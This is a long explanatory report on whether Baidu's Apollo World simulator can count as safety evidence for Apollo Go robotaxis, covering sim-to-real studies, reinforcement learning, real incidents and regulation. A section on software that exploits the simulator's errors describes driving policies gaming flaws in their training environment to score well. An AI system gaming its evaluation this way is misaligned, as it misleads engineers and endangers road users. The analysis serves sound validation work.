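The result depends on the frequencies as much as on the simulation. If children run into the road ten times as often as the engineers assume, the total rises to 2.1 failures per million kilometres. The frequencies can also change with the software, since other drivers cut in more often when a car leaves larger gaps. The sum leaves out scenes that nobody has thought of, so it tends to understate the danger.

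Engineers can apply the same correction to individual simulated drives instead of scene types. They weight each failure by the drive's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. If a situation is 100 times as common in the test as in real traffic, each failure in it counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate becomes unreliable when the test makes a common situation too rare, because a single failure can then have a weight large enough to determine the result.

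### What a simulated kilometre costs

The companies have strong financial reasons to move testing into simulators. Frank McCleary of the consultancy Arthur D. Little told Reuters that Chinese robotaxi companies, many of which leave the cost of owning fleets to partners, still have to pay for training models and for vehicles. He added that how quickly they can launch depends on how well the technology can adapt to a new environment. 魏 argues that driving enough kilometres from scratch in a new city takes time and money and may still miss rare dangers.

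Baidu has not published the cost of a kilometre in Apollo World, but a rough estimate is possible. If a test car and its safety driver cost 1,000 yuan (about $140) a day and cover 91 kilometres, each kilometre costs 11 yuan. If a virtual car needs eight graphics processors at 15 yuan an hour each and covers 25 kilometres an hour, a virtual kilometre costs 4.8 yuan. On these assumptions, ordinary driving costs about half as much in the simulator as on the road. The saving on selected scenes is much larger. In the simulator, 10,000 close cut-ins would cost about 10,000 yuan, compared with 110 million yuan on the road.

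The computation needed for a virtual kilometre also depends on what the simulator produces. Describing the position, direction, speed and size of 100 road users takes 600 numbers per time step, or six per road user. Ten colour images of 1600 by 900 pixels contain about 43 million numbers, and lidar data adds more. A simulator that only moves objects around can therefore produce many thousands of times more kilometres with the same computers. Reactive traffic also adds computation. Luo and colleagues describe simulation with reactive road users as computationally demanding, while simulation with road users on fixed paths needs little computation.

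This makes mileage a poor way to compare Apollo World with the simulators of rival robotaxi companies, such as Pony.ai's PonyWorld and WeRide's GENESIS. A simulator that generated only the movements of objects could not test an end-to-end driving model, which needs sensor data, no matter how many kilometres it covered. A fair comparison would count only kilometres with the same sensor data and equally reactive traffic, and would include the number of dangerous scenes.

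### Finding faults before the road test

Apollo World could save real kilometres even if Baidu kept its 700,000-kilometre rule unchanged. Suppose Baidu starts counting again from zero after every dangerous situation. If these occur once every r kilometres on average, the expected total distance until a version completes n kilometres without one is

expected distance = r × (e^(n/r) − 1)

For a version that has a dangerous situation every 350,000 kilometres on average, the expected road test is 2.2 million kilometres long. If engineers first use the simulator to find and fix three quarters of its faults, weighted by how often they cause dangerous situations, that average rises to 1.4 million kilometres and the expected road test shrinks to about 910,000. This saves 1.3 million kilometres of real driving, even though virtual kilometres don't count as evidence of safety.

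Simulation can also help interpret the road test. When a safety driver takes over, nobody knows for certain whether the car would have crashed. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can analyse such cases to estimate what the car would have done on its own. In Apollo World, engineers could rerun the scene many times without the takeover and count how often it ends in a collision.

Finding faults this way requires less of the simulator than measuring a failure rate does. Apollo World can get the frequency of a dangerous merge wrong and still reveal that the AI Driver handles it badly. Engineers can then check the fault on a test track before they change the software. The safety driver still has to find any faults on the road that the simulator does not reveal.

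## Experiments on whether results in generated worlds hold on real roads

Baidu judges physical accuracy partly by whether abilities learned in simulation still work on real roads. The difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on real roads is called the sim-to-real gap. It can arise because generated images lack the glare and dirt of real ones, the simulated car brakes or turns differently from the real car, or simulated pedestrians are more careful than real people. A simulator may model one of these accurately and another badly.

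*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), an overview of the research, distinguishes the reality gap from simulator randomness, which makes repeated runs of the same test end differently. This randomness still makes the gap harder to measure. If the software fails three of ten simulated runs and then passes a single run on the road, nobody can tell whether the results agree.

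Measuring the gap takes results from real vehicles. These are expensive, so many researchers compare their simulator with another simulator instead.

### Comparisons with real vehicles

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, reports one of the most direct comparisons. Xiaomi's researchers ran six versions of their driving software in a world model that generates video for up to seven cameras, and compared the results with tests in real vehicles. For both faults the paper reports, dangerous lane changes and slowing down too late, the six versions ranked in the same order in both settings. A random ranking of six versions would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the order from the real vehicles.

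The correlation between simulated and real results was −0.88 for lane changes and −0.84 for late slowing. The researchers do not explain the minus sign. Presumably one setting counted faults while the other gave points for avoiding them. With only six versions, the strength of the relation is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. Xiaomi also does not report the number of drives or the fault rates. The rankings could have matched even if a version made a dangerous lane change every 1,000 kilometres on the road but only every 10,000 in the simulator.

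Luo and colleagues compared individual drives instead of software versions. They measured the distances at intersections described earlier and how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, and repeated both measurements on 75 drives along curvy roads. The correlation between the real drives and their simulated copies was above 0.9 for both measures. NVIDIA claims a similar benefit for its open-source driving simulator, AlpaSim, saying that simulated drives reduce the variance of important real-world measurements.

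Luo and colleagues used the same driving software for every drive. The high correlation therefore shows that the simulator can distinguish a tight junction from a spacious one, but not that it can distinguish a good version of the software from a bad one. Baidu needs to compare versions to decide which one to release.

Other researchers have studied single causes of the gap. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested the same driving system on the road, in an ordinary simulator, and in a simulator with images reconstructed from real recordings, with three runs in each. With the reconstructed images, the car followed its real path more closely than in the ordinary simulator, and its steering was stable in every run. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that artificial-looking images alone can change how a car drives.

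A simulator can look accurate on one measure of a car's motion and be far off on others. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real stunt driving. The angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel peaked at about 85 degrees in simulation and 87.6 in reality. But the simulated car reached 12.8 metres per second, while the real one reached only 5.6. Peak sideways acceleration in simulation was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, and body roll was about a tenth of the real value.

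The British company Wayve offers its world model GAIA-3 for validating driving software. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the model has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as its predecessor, and that Wayve says early studies found its simulated tests closely matched real driving. The article gives neither a correlation nor a number of drives. Wayve also says that the share of synthetic tests it has to reject fell fivefold. This probably means that more of the generated scenes are usable, but it doesn't show whether a car that passes in them would pass on the road. Wayve is studying that question with the University of Warwick in DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government.

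### Comparisons with another simulator

AlpaSim tests driving software in reconstructions of real scenes. In its main public contest, most scenes last about 20 seconds. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says the contest measures how long a model can drive without causing an incident such as a collision or leaving the road. *Argus* (2026) explains that the reconstructions are accurate only near the path of the original recording, so AlpaSim keeps the car within four metres of it. The car can change one lane but cannot take a different turning. The other road users replay their recorded movements, according to *Lao Siji* (2026). The contest can therefore show whether software steers well from realistic images, but not whether it can negotiate a merge.

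Nvidia's researchers also replaced AlpaSim's reconstructed images with ones generated by a world model, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026). They repeated the comparison with several kinds of driving software, keeping the traffic, physics and starting positions the same so that any change in the driving must come from the images. Because the baseline was a reconstruction rather than a real road, software could drive identically in both simulators and still drive differently in a real car.

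*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a substitute for closed-loop simulation that requires less computation. The driving software plans four seconds ahead from a recorded moment, then another four from synthetic images. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that the synthetic images depend on the first plan. The method's scores correlated strongly with those from eight-second runs in nuPlan. But nuPlan is itself a simulator, so the experiment shows that one simulated test can substitute for another and provides no evidence about real roads.

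Even two simulated tests can rank the same driving software differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares scores from short tests on recorded scenes with results from CARLA, the game-like simulator mentioned earlier. Across seven driving models, the average distance from the path a human had driven did not correlate with closed-loop performance. A score that included collisions and progress correlated better but still ranked some models in the wrong order, which the researchers attribute to the trade-off between safety and progress.

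Agreement also weakens along a chain of tests. If a cheap test has a correlation of 0.8 with a simulator, and the simulator has a correlation of 0.8 with the road, the correlation between the cheap test and the road can be as low as

0.8 × 0.8 − √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.28

For pseudo-simulation, the researchers measured only the first link.

### Training by trial and error

Most end-to-end driving models learn by imitating human drivers. Their training data contains few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because the human drivers rarely made one. A small steering error can take the car into a position the data did not cover, where the model makes a larger error. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests in which two well-known research models, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of simulated encounters with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle.

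Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can teach the software to recover from its own mistakes. The software has to make those mistakes to learn from them, so developers train it in simulation.

Xiaomi's researchers did this inside their world model. At each step, the software received a weighted sum of rewards and penalties for progress, comfort, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Another penalty depended on t, the number of seconds until the car would hit something if nothing changed:

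penalty = (3 − t) / 1.5, limited to values between 0 and 1

The penalty starts below three seconds, reaches 0.5 at 2.25 seconds, and is highest at 1.5 seconds and below. A second network estimated how much reward to expect in each situation, and training made the software more likely to repeat actions that earned more than this estimate. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much each update can change the software, so that a few lucky runs do not distort its behaviour.

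The researchers then tested the software in 1,000 scenes from NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark, and compared it with the two models they had based its design on.

| Model | Collisions | Scenes completed | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, without this training | 1.4% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| ST-JEPA, without this training | 1.2% | 95.2% | 84.7% |
| Xiaomi's model, after this training | 0.4% | 96.3% | 84.5% |

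The better of the two existing models provides the closest "before" figure. From that baseline, collisions fell from 12 to 4 with almost no loss of progress, so the software did not avoid collisions simply by driving more cautiously. But the numbers are small. If all 16 collisions happened in different scenes, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* tests the trained model on new scenes, but in the same simulator it was trained in, and includes no road test. Scores from such a test can also mislead. In one example, the older model waited behind a parked vehicle until a car hit it from behind, while the newly trained model steered around the parked vehicle. If the car behind was following a recorded path, the crash may have been one of the false crashes that log replay produces.

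*DreamerAD* (2026) describes similar training inside another learned world model. The software learned to stop behind stationary vehicles it had previously hit, but this result again comes only from the NAVSIM benchmark. NVIDIA now offers AlpaGym, a tool for reinforcement learning in AlpaSim, so more results of this kind are likely.

### Crashes missing from the training data

A fleet's recordings contain many dangerous moments but very few crashes, because somebody usually brakes or swerves in time. A world model trained on these recordings can learn that danger nearly always ends safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measures this effect.

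The researchers tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. They gave each model the camera image from half a second before the impact and the path the car actually took. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers seven metres in that time, so most of these crashes could no longer be avoided. Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12.

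The generated car most often avoided a collision by departing from the trajectory it had been given, for example by slowing down. In other scenes, the other vehicle matched its speed so that the gap never closed, or it swerved, accelerated away or faded from the picture. Each of these would spoil a driving test. If the software fails to brake and the simulator slows the car anyway, the test wrongly credits the software with braking.

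To fix this, the researchers trained a new model on about 6,200 crash clips and ordinary driving, and gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. It generated a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. It also generated false collisions in 8% of 50 uneventful dashcam clips, compared with 2% for the older models, and in at most 1% of clips from the nuScenes dataset. The new model had some advantage because the crash scenes came from the same collection as its training clips, though from different videos.

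The researchers also ran six trials in which a human drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a test route. The world models only had to help choose between driving on and braking, at ten moments per trial. Before the dummy began to cross, Vista led to the right choice every time and the new model 90% of the time. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model led to braking every time and Vista only 30% of the time. Vista often failed because the dummy in its video stayed at the same distance as the van approached.

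Apollo World's separate traffic model should keep a pedestrian from fading away, but it too learned mostly from drives without collisions.

### A pedestrian who always stops

Suppose a car is travelling at 36 kilometres an hour, or 10 metres per second, when a pedestrian 20 metres ahead walks towards its lane. Both versions of the software brake at 7 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 7.1 metres. Version A starts braking after 0.3 seconds and version B after 1.5 seconds.

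| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before braking | 3 m | 15 m |
| Total stopping distance | 10.1 m | 22.1 m |
| If the pedestrian stops at the kerb | no collision | no collision |
| If the pedestrian keeps walking | no collision | collision at about 20 km/h |

In a simulator where pedestrians always stop in time, both versions complete 1,000 runs without a collision. If 5% of real pedestrians kept walking into the car's path, version B would hit someone in 50 of 1,000 real encounters. More simulator runs would not reveal these collisions.

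Training in the same simulator would make the software worse. Suppose the software loses 0.1 points for the delay when it brakes early and 10 points for a collision. If 5% of pedestrians walk on, it loses 0.5 points on average by not braking early, so it learns to brake. If none walk on, it loses nothing by not braking, so training favours version B.

If only 0.5% of the simulated pedestrians kept walking, version B would still have about five collisions in 1,000 runs, and engineers would notice. A sensible test would therefore include some pedestrians who never stop, however rare they are in traffic.

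### Scenes that drift

The drift described earlier can get worse when driving software acts on the generated images, because the two systems' errors can reinforce each other. If a lane marking moves 20 centimetres to the left, the software steers left to follow it, and the next image shows the street from that wrong position. *ZYT-World* (2026) therefore treats a closed-loop world model as part of a control system, not just a video generator.

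In Xiaomi's figures, quality falls as videos get longer. For six-camera videos, the FID (lower is better) rose from 19.6 over 21 frames to 58.9 over 211 frames. With one camera, it rose only from 12.1 to 25.6. In a separate test, the model tracked an object's outline. The overlap with the true outline, as a share of the two outlines' combined area, fell from 0.67 at the start to 0.55 after ten time steps and 0.17 after thirty.

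Xiaomi addresses this by building a three-dimensional reconstruction of the street from real recordings and giving the generator a picture of it for each new position. The lane markings then come from the reconstruction instead of the previous generated image. This helps only where the cameras recorded the street, and the generator still has to fill in the rest.

### Software that exploits the simulator's errors

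A score in simulation is the software's true ability plus an error caused by the simulator. When developers choose the version with the highest score, they tend to choose one whose error raised its score. Suppose 100 versions are equally good on the road, and the simulator's errors shift their scores randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The best score will then be about 2.5 points too high on average, or about 3.2 points with 1,000 versions.

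Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it compares a very large number of small variations and moves towards whatever scores well. If simulated drivers yield too readily, for example, the software can learn to force its way into a lane. *LaWanle* leaves out CARLA tests for a related reason. CARLA has artificial images and a small number of scripted scenes, so software can score well by adapting to the simulator rather than by driving well.

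AlpaSim already lets engineers swap the image generator while keeping everything else the same. They could also swap the traffic model, since a trick that works on one set of simulated drivers should often fail on another. But two traffic models trained on the same recordings may share mistakes.

### An experiment that would test Apollo World

Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging world models in safety-critical uses. Baidu could produce much better evidence by running several versions of the AI Driver both in Apollo World and on the road, using software and test cars it already has.

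Robotics researchers have tested on a smaller scale whether results in generated worlds hold in reality. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared the results of eight robot-control models in a generated world with a leaderboard of real-world results and found a correlation of 0.989. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations on four tasks, but the robots scored slightly higher in simulation than in reality. These tasks are short and involve no road users who respond to the robot, so they are weak evidence that results from generated traffic would hold on real roads.

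A world model can also make an important mistake even when its scores correlate highly with the reference scores. *PrimeSim* (2026) includes a world model whose scores for eight robot-control models had a correlation of 0.91 with those from another simulator, used as the reference. But the world model gave the best robot-control model a score of 66.7% instead of 85%, and ranked it below two weaker ones.

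Baidu would therefore have to compare both rankings and rates, as the invented figures below illustrate. They give the number of dangerous moments per 10,000 kilometres for four versions of the software.

| Version | Road | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Simulator X's results correlate perfectly with those from the road and rank every version correctly, but they make each version look twice as safe as it is. Simulator Y is closer to the real rates for the first two versions and has a correlation of 0.98, but it would lead Baidu to release version 3 instead of version 4. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) proposes an additional measure that weights each ranking error by the real difference between the two versions, so swapping versions 3 and 4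 counts much less than swapping versions 1 and 4.

A realistic trial might use eight versions of the driving software, including some that failed Baidu's road test, because it couldn't rank versions that all drive equally well. Each version would drive 50,000 kilometres on real roads with a safety driver and the same distance in Apollo World, in the same districts and at the same times of day. Engineers would count how often the car comes within one second of a collision. If that happened every 1,000 kilometres, each version would have about 50 near-collisions on the road, with a statistical error of about 14%. This is enough to distinguish versions whose near-collision rates differ by a factor of two, but not versions whose rates differ by 10%.

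The road part of the experiment would require 400,000 kilometres of driving, less than Baidu drives to approve a single version. Apollo World could simulate the same distance in four days at its claimed maximum rate, and Baidu could repeat the simulation several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

The test should include four versions trained in Apollo World and four that were not. If Apollo World understates the danger by the same factor for all eight, Baidu can correct for it. If it understates the danger mainly for the versions trained there, they have learned to exploit its errors, and no single correction will work.

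Baidu should also record the simulated results before the road tests begin, so that nobody can adjust the simulator to match them. Repeating the trial in a city left out of Apollo World's training data would show whether the results also match in places Apollo Go has not yet served, where Baidu most wants to reduce road testing.

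## Apollo Go's accidents and stoppages on public roads

Engineers can also judge Apollo World by asking whether tests in a simulated city would have exposed the faults behind Apollo Go's real failures before they happened. The two best-documented failures are a car's fall into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025 and the simultaneous stoppage of about 100 cars in Wuhan in March 2026.

### The fall into a pit in Chongqing

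On 6 August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying one passenger fell into a construction pit in Yongchuan, a district of Chongqing in southwestern China. The passenger was unhurt, and local residents helped her out with a ladder, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China, raising safety concerns* (2025).

The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* cites witnesses who said the pit was fenced off with barricades and warning signs. It was unclear whether the car hit a barrier before it fell. Baidu called safety its "top priority" and pointed to more than 100 million kilometres without an accident for which it was liable, but this does not explain why the car drove into the pit.

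### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped on roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). GDN Online cites a traffic police officer who said the stoppage affected at least 100 cars. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides.

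Police reported no injuries, although other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours because the car stopped on an elevated road. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because of heavy traffic. After about 30 minutes, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue".

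The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in the driving software. In July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the news site 凤凰网, asserted without giving a source that lost contact had triggered the cars' minimal-risk response, in which a car stops itself after detecting a serious fault. The message in the car and the number of cars that stopped together fit this explanation, but Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September.

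### The permit freeze and the return to Wuhan

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Three national agencies then met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review the robotaxis' safety, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). China also stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, so companies could not add cars, start test projects or enter new cities. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services continued normally. An earlier freeze connected with Baidu in late 2024 followed protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs.

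The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that some cities gradually began issuing permits again after regulators completed an industry-wide review in late June. One of the first new permits went to Momenta, another Chinese developer, for trials in Shenzhen.

Apollo Go's own service took longer to recover, both in Wuhan and in some other cities. In late June, it was operating normally again in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou but still offered no rides in Nanjing or Hefei, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could book cars again in three Wuhan districts. Some users in Caidian, one of the three, waited a long time without getting a car.

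Apollo Go's return was still incomplete in late November. Local authorities cited in 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) said the company was running road tests in Wuhan's economic development zone to prepare for a phased commercial return. Wuhan had been Apollo Go's largest area of fully driverless operation.

### Sorting the failures by cause

A robotaxi can fail because its software misjudges the scene, because it misjudges what another road user will do, or because of a problem in the network, remote-assistance system or fleet-management software. The table groups three Apollo Go incidents by these causes. The causes listed are only likely, because Baidu has not published a detailed explanation of the Chongqing or Wuhan failure.

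| Likely cause | Incident | What a simulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the scene | Fall into a pit, Chongqing, 2025 | Pits, barriers and signs that look right to cameras and lidar |
| Misjudging another road user | Collision with a pedestrian, 2024 | Pedestrians who sometimes cross on red |
| Network or fleet systems | Mass stoppage, Wuhan, 2026 | The data connection, Baidu's servers and its support staff |

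Apollo World generates streets, traffic and sensor data, so Baidu could in principle have used it to simulate the Chongqing and pedestrian incidents in advance. Simulating the Wuhan stoppage would also have required connecting Apollo World to the fleet's other systems or to copies of them.

### Rehearsing a pit

A pit is harder for a car to detect than a barrier. If a lidar sits two metres above the road and a pit five metres long begins 20 metres ahead, a beam that just clears the near edge falls only another half metre before it hits the far wall. The lidar cannot detect the bottom of the pit from that distance, so the main evidence is a five-metre gap in the points that normally come back from the road.

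Apollo World would have to reproduce that gap in the road. Nearly every road in a fleet's recordings is unbroken, so a model trained on them may fill in the missing surface. The drawing that guides Apollo World's sensor data shows only the road and a box for each road user, so it would not show a pit. Engineers could instead start from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real building site, since Apollo World can use reconstructed streets as a guide.

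Engineers could then run the scene by day and at night, with all the barriers standing, one knocked over, or none at all. If the AI Driver stopped for the barriers but drove into an unfenced pit, the fault would lie in how it recognises the road surface. If it drove through intact barriers, they would look for a different fault. The test could end when a wheel crossed the edge of the pit, so Apollo World would not have to simulate the fall.

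This would probably have been a useful test before August 2025, because roadworks are common and engineers could have foreseen the need to include them. But if Apollo World generated smooth road in place of the hole, the AI Driver would pass the test without encountering a hole. Before relying on the test, engineers would have to compare the generated lidar points with a scan of a real pit.

### People who behave unexpectedly

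In July 2024, a driverless Baidu car hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light. ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* reports that social media comments largely supported Baidu because the pedestrian had broken the law. That does not settle whether the car could have avoided the collision. Engineers could test this by simulating the scene many times, with pedestrians entering the road at different moments, and counting a collision as a failure if an earlier reaction would have prevented it.

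Baidu's strongest argument for Apollo World is that nobody can safely stage cases like these on real roads, such as a child running out or a person lying down in the car's blind spot. Gasgoo adds that engineers cannot schedule such events or repeat them exactly.

Engineers can stage some of these events on a closed track with dummies. Testing every combination of ten running speeds, ten starting points and ten distances from the car would take 1,000 runs, or about 167 hours at ten minutes each. One virtual car could complete them in less than three hours if each simulated run lasted ten seconds. A sensible programme would repeat a few dozen of the tests on the track to check that the simulated results match.

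A person lying in a blind spot poses a different problem, because the sensors may not detect them at all. The AI Driver has to keep track of anyone who walks in front of the car and does not reappear. Apollo World has to do the same, or the person may disappear from the simulation as soon as no sensor detects them. Its separate traffic model should help.

Apollo World may be less reliable when a person lying on the road is partly visible. Its sensor generator was trained on about 460 hours of driving, which probably include very few people in that position, so the generated image could look unlike a real person lying down. If the AI Driver passed a test in Apollo World, that would be better evidence that it remembers people than that it recognises them lying down.

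### Why the Wuhan failure lies outside the simulated street

A robotaxi's behaviour can depend on messages from Baidu's servers as well as on its sensors. With m for the state of the connection, its action is

a[t] = f(sensor data up to t, m[t])

Apollo World varies the sensor data. If the simulated car stays connected throughout a test, the test will not show what happens when the connection fails, however many kilometres it covers. Baidu's virtual trips begin with a taxi order, but the company has not said whether that order passes through a copy of the real fleet software.

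Engineers could still use Apollo World to test part of the Wuhan failure. They could set m to "lost" while the AI Driver is on an elevated road and see whether it pulls over or stops in its lane. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over. The stranded passenger's car eventually left the main carriageway after the in-car help system responded, so at least that car could still move.

Stopping in a fast lane can be dangerous even when the software treats it as the safest response. Suppose a driver is travelling at 80 kilometres an hour when the car in front changes lane, revealing a stationary robotaxi 40 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the driver's car covers 33 metres before it begins to brake. On a dry road, it hits the robotaxi at about 72 kilometres an hour.

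China's regulators have since addressed this kind of failure. 王 reports that the June draft of a mandatory safety standard requires a car to handle a loss of communication safely on its own. China introduced mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in August, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argues that centralised cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to shutdowns, and counts Wuhan as the second mass robotaxi failure in just under four months. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco had put out traffic lights and Waymo's cars stopped, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Apollo World could simulate a junction with dark traffic lights for one car, but that test would not show what happens when a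 whole fleet meets such junctions on the same evening.

The number of cars that stop at once matters because they all need the same recovery crews and support lines. Suppose Baidu has 20 crews in a city and each needs 20 minutes per car. If 100 cars break down at different times over several days, a crew is nearly always free, but if all 100 stop at once, the crews need 100 minutes to move the last one. Support lines also fill up. One passenger in Wuhan reportedly called customer service more than 20 times before getting through.

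To rehearse this, engineers would need many virtual cars in one shared city, connected to a copy of Baidu's servers and a model of its support staff. They could then cut the connection, overload a server or install a faulty update. Most of these tests would not need camera images or lidar data, so a much simpler simulator could run them more cheaply.

Baidu's 700,000-kilometre road test is not a reliable check for such failures either, because the chance of an outage depends more on time than on distance. If outages happened once a year on average, a 77-day road test with 100 cars would have only a 19% chance of including one. A test in Apollo World would include an outage only if engineers added it.

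### What Baidu's safety record counts

Baidu's most specific published safety figure is the distance its cars travel per airbag deployment. In February 2026 it reported an average of 12 million kilometres, based on internal data, according to EVMagz. By then the fleet had driven more than 300 million kilometres. If the average covers all of that driving, it implies about 25 deployments. Because that number is small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between one per 8 million and one per 19 million kilometres.

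Airbag deployments are a useful measure of severe crashes because a sensor in the car triggers them, so counting them requires less judgement than applying a term such as "major accident". To compare the figure with human driving, Baidu would need the airbag deployment rate for human drivers in similar cars on the same streets. Ordinary crash statistics are unsuitable because they include many crashes too mild to set off an airbag.

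The measure also doesn't capture much of what went wrong in the incidents above. Stopping in a fast lane does not set off a car's airbags. Front airbags usually don't deploy when another vehicle hits the car from behind, and they rarely deploy when the car hits a pedestrian. The Wuhan stoppage may therefore have left this figure unchanged even though it closed the service across the city. 杨 reports that Baidu's third-quarter results again described the safety record as excellent.

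Counting only accidents for which Baidu is liable can leave out some that a better driver would have avoided. If a car hits a pedestrian who is crossing on red, for example, the company may not be liable, even if a better driver would have stopped in time. Apollo Go's *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility* presents the service as a way to eliminate accidents caused by human error. A fair safety record should also include failures that human drivers do not have, such as 100 cars stopping because of one fault.

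### How much of the record describes the new software

东方财富网 describes Apollo Go as the only service in China running Level 4 cars at scale on end-to-end technology, with over one million kilometres of fully driverless end-to-end operation ("端到端全无人运营超百万公里"). This figure helps narrow down how much of Apollo Go's record comes from end-to-end software. Baidu's wording refers to driving with nobody at the wheel, so the figure appears to leave out road tests with a safety driver.

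A Chinese company would normally advertise "over ten million" (超千万) once it reached that number, so "over one million" probably means between one and ten million kilometres, at most about 4% of Apollo Go's driverless total. At its third-quarter pace, the whole fleet would drive one million kilometres in less than three days, which fits poorly with the phrase "at scale".

The older record is still relevant to the parts that the new software shares with the old, such as the vehicles, the sensors and the support centre. Replacing the driving software would not by itself prevent another stoppage like the one in Wuhan, because the new cars could depend on the same servers. The Chongqing fall is hard to attribute to either the old or the new software because Baidu has not said which version the car was running.

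One million kilometres is too short a distance to compare the airbag deployment rates of the old and new software. If the new software matched the old rate of one per 12 million kilometres, it would have a 92% chance of driving one million without a deployment. At five times the old rate, the chance would still be 66%. Over ten million kilometres, software with that higher rate would have less than a 2% chance of having no deployments. The whole fleet could cover that distance in about four weeks if every car used the new software, but this would mean testing it with passengers on board.

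## Rules on when simulation counts as safety evidence

Government authorities decide whether a robotaxi may use public roads and how much simulated driving counts as evidence of its safety. Baidu calls Apollo World an examiner of driving safety, but passing its tests does not grant that permission. The main rules are a United Nations regulation, a European Union regulation and a mandatory Chinese standard. All three allow simulation alongside tests with real cars, but only the EU regulation was in force in early December 2026.

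### The United Nations regulation

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, approved in June 2026 the first global rules for fully automated driving. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, give the date as 24 June.

There are two versions because countries cooperate on vehicle rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers the same subject, but each country has to bring it into its own law before it takes effect there, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety agency.

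The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to the treaty's members on 30 July. It takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A member can also choose not to apply it from that date.

Both texts will probably change. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports that China, the EU, the United States and four other members asked WP.29 in November to authorise amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an October paper by the European Commission on testing and simulation provisions that need further work.

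### What a safety case has to show

Both UN texts centre on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on this argument, the company's safety management and its monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

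A safety case for Apollo Go might include the claim that the AI Driver merges safely onto elevated roads in Shenzhen. Baidu could support this claim with 10,000 simulated merges, 50 on a test track and several hundred on public roads. It would also have to explain why the simulated merges resemble real ones, because otherwise the simulations would add little evidence.

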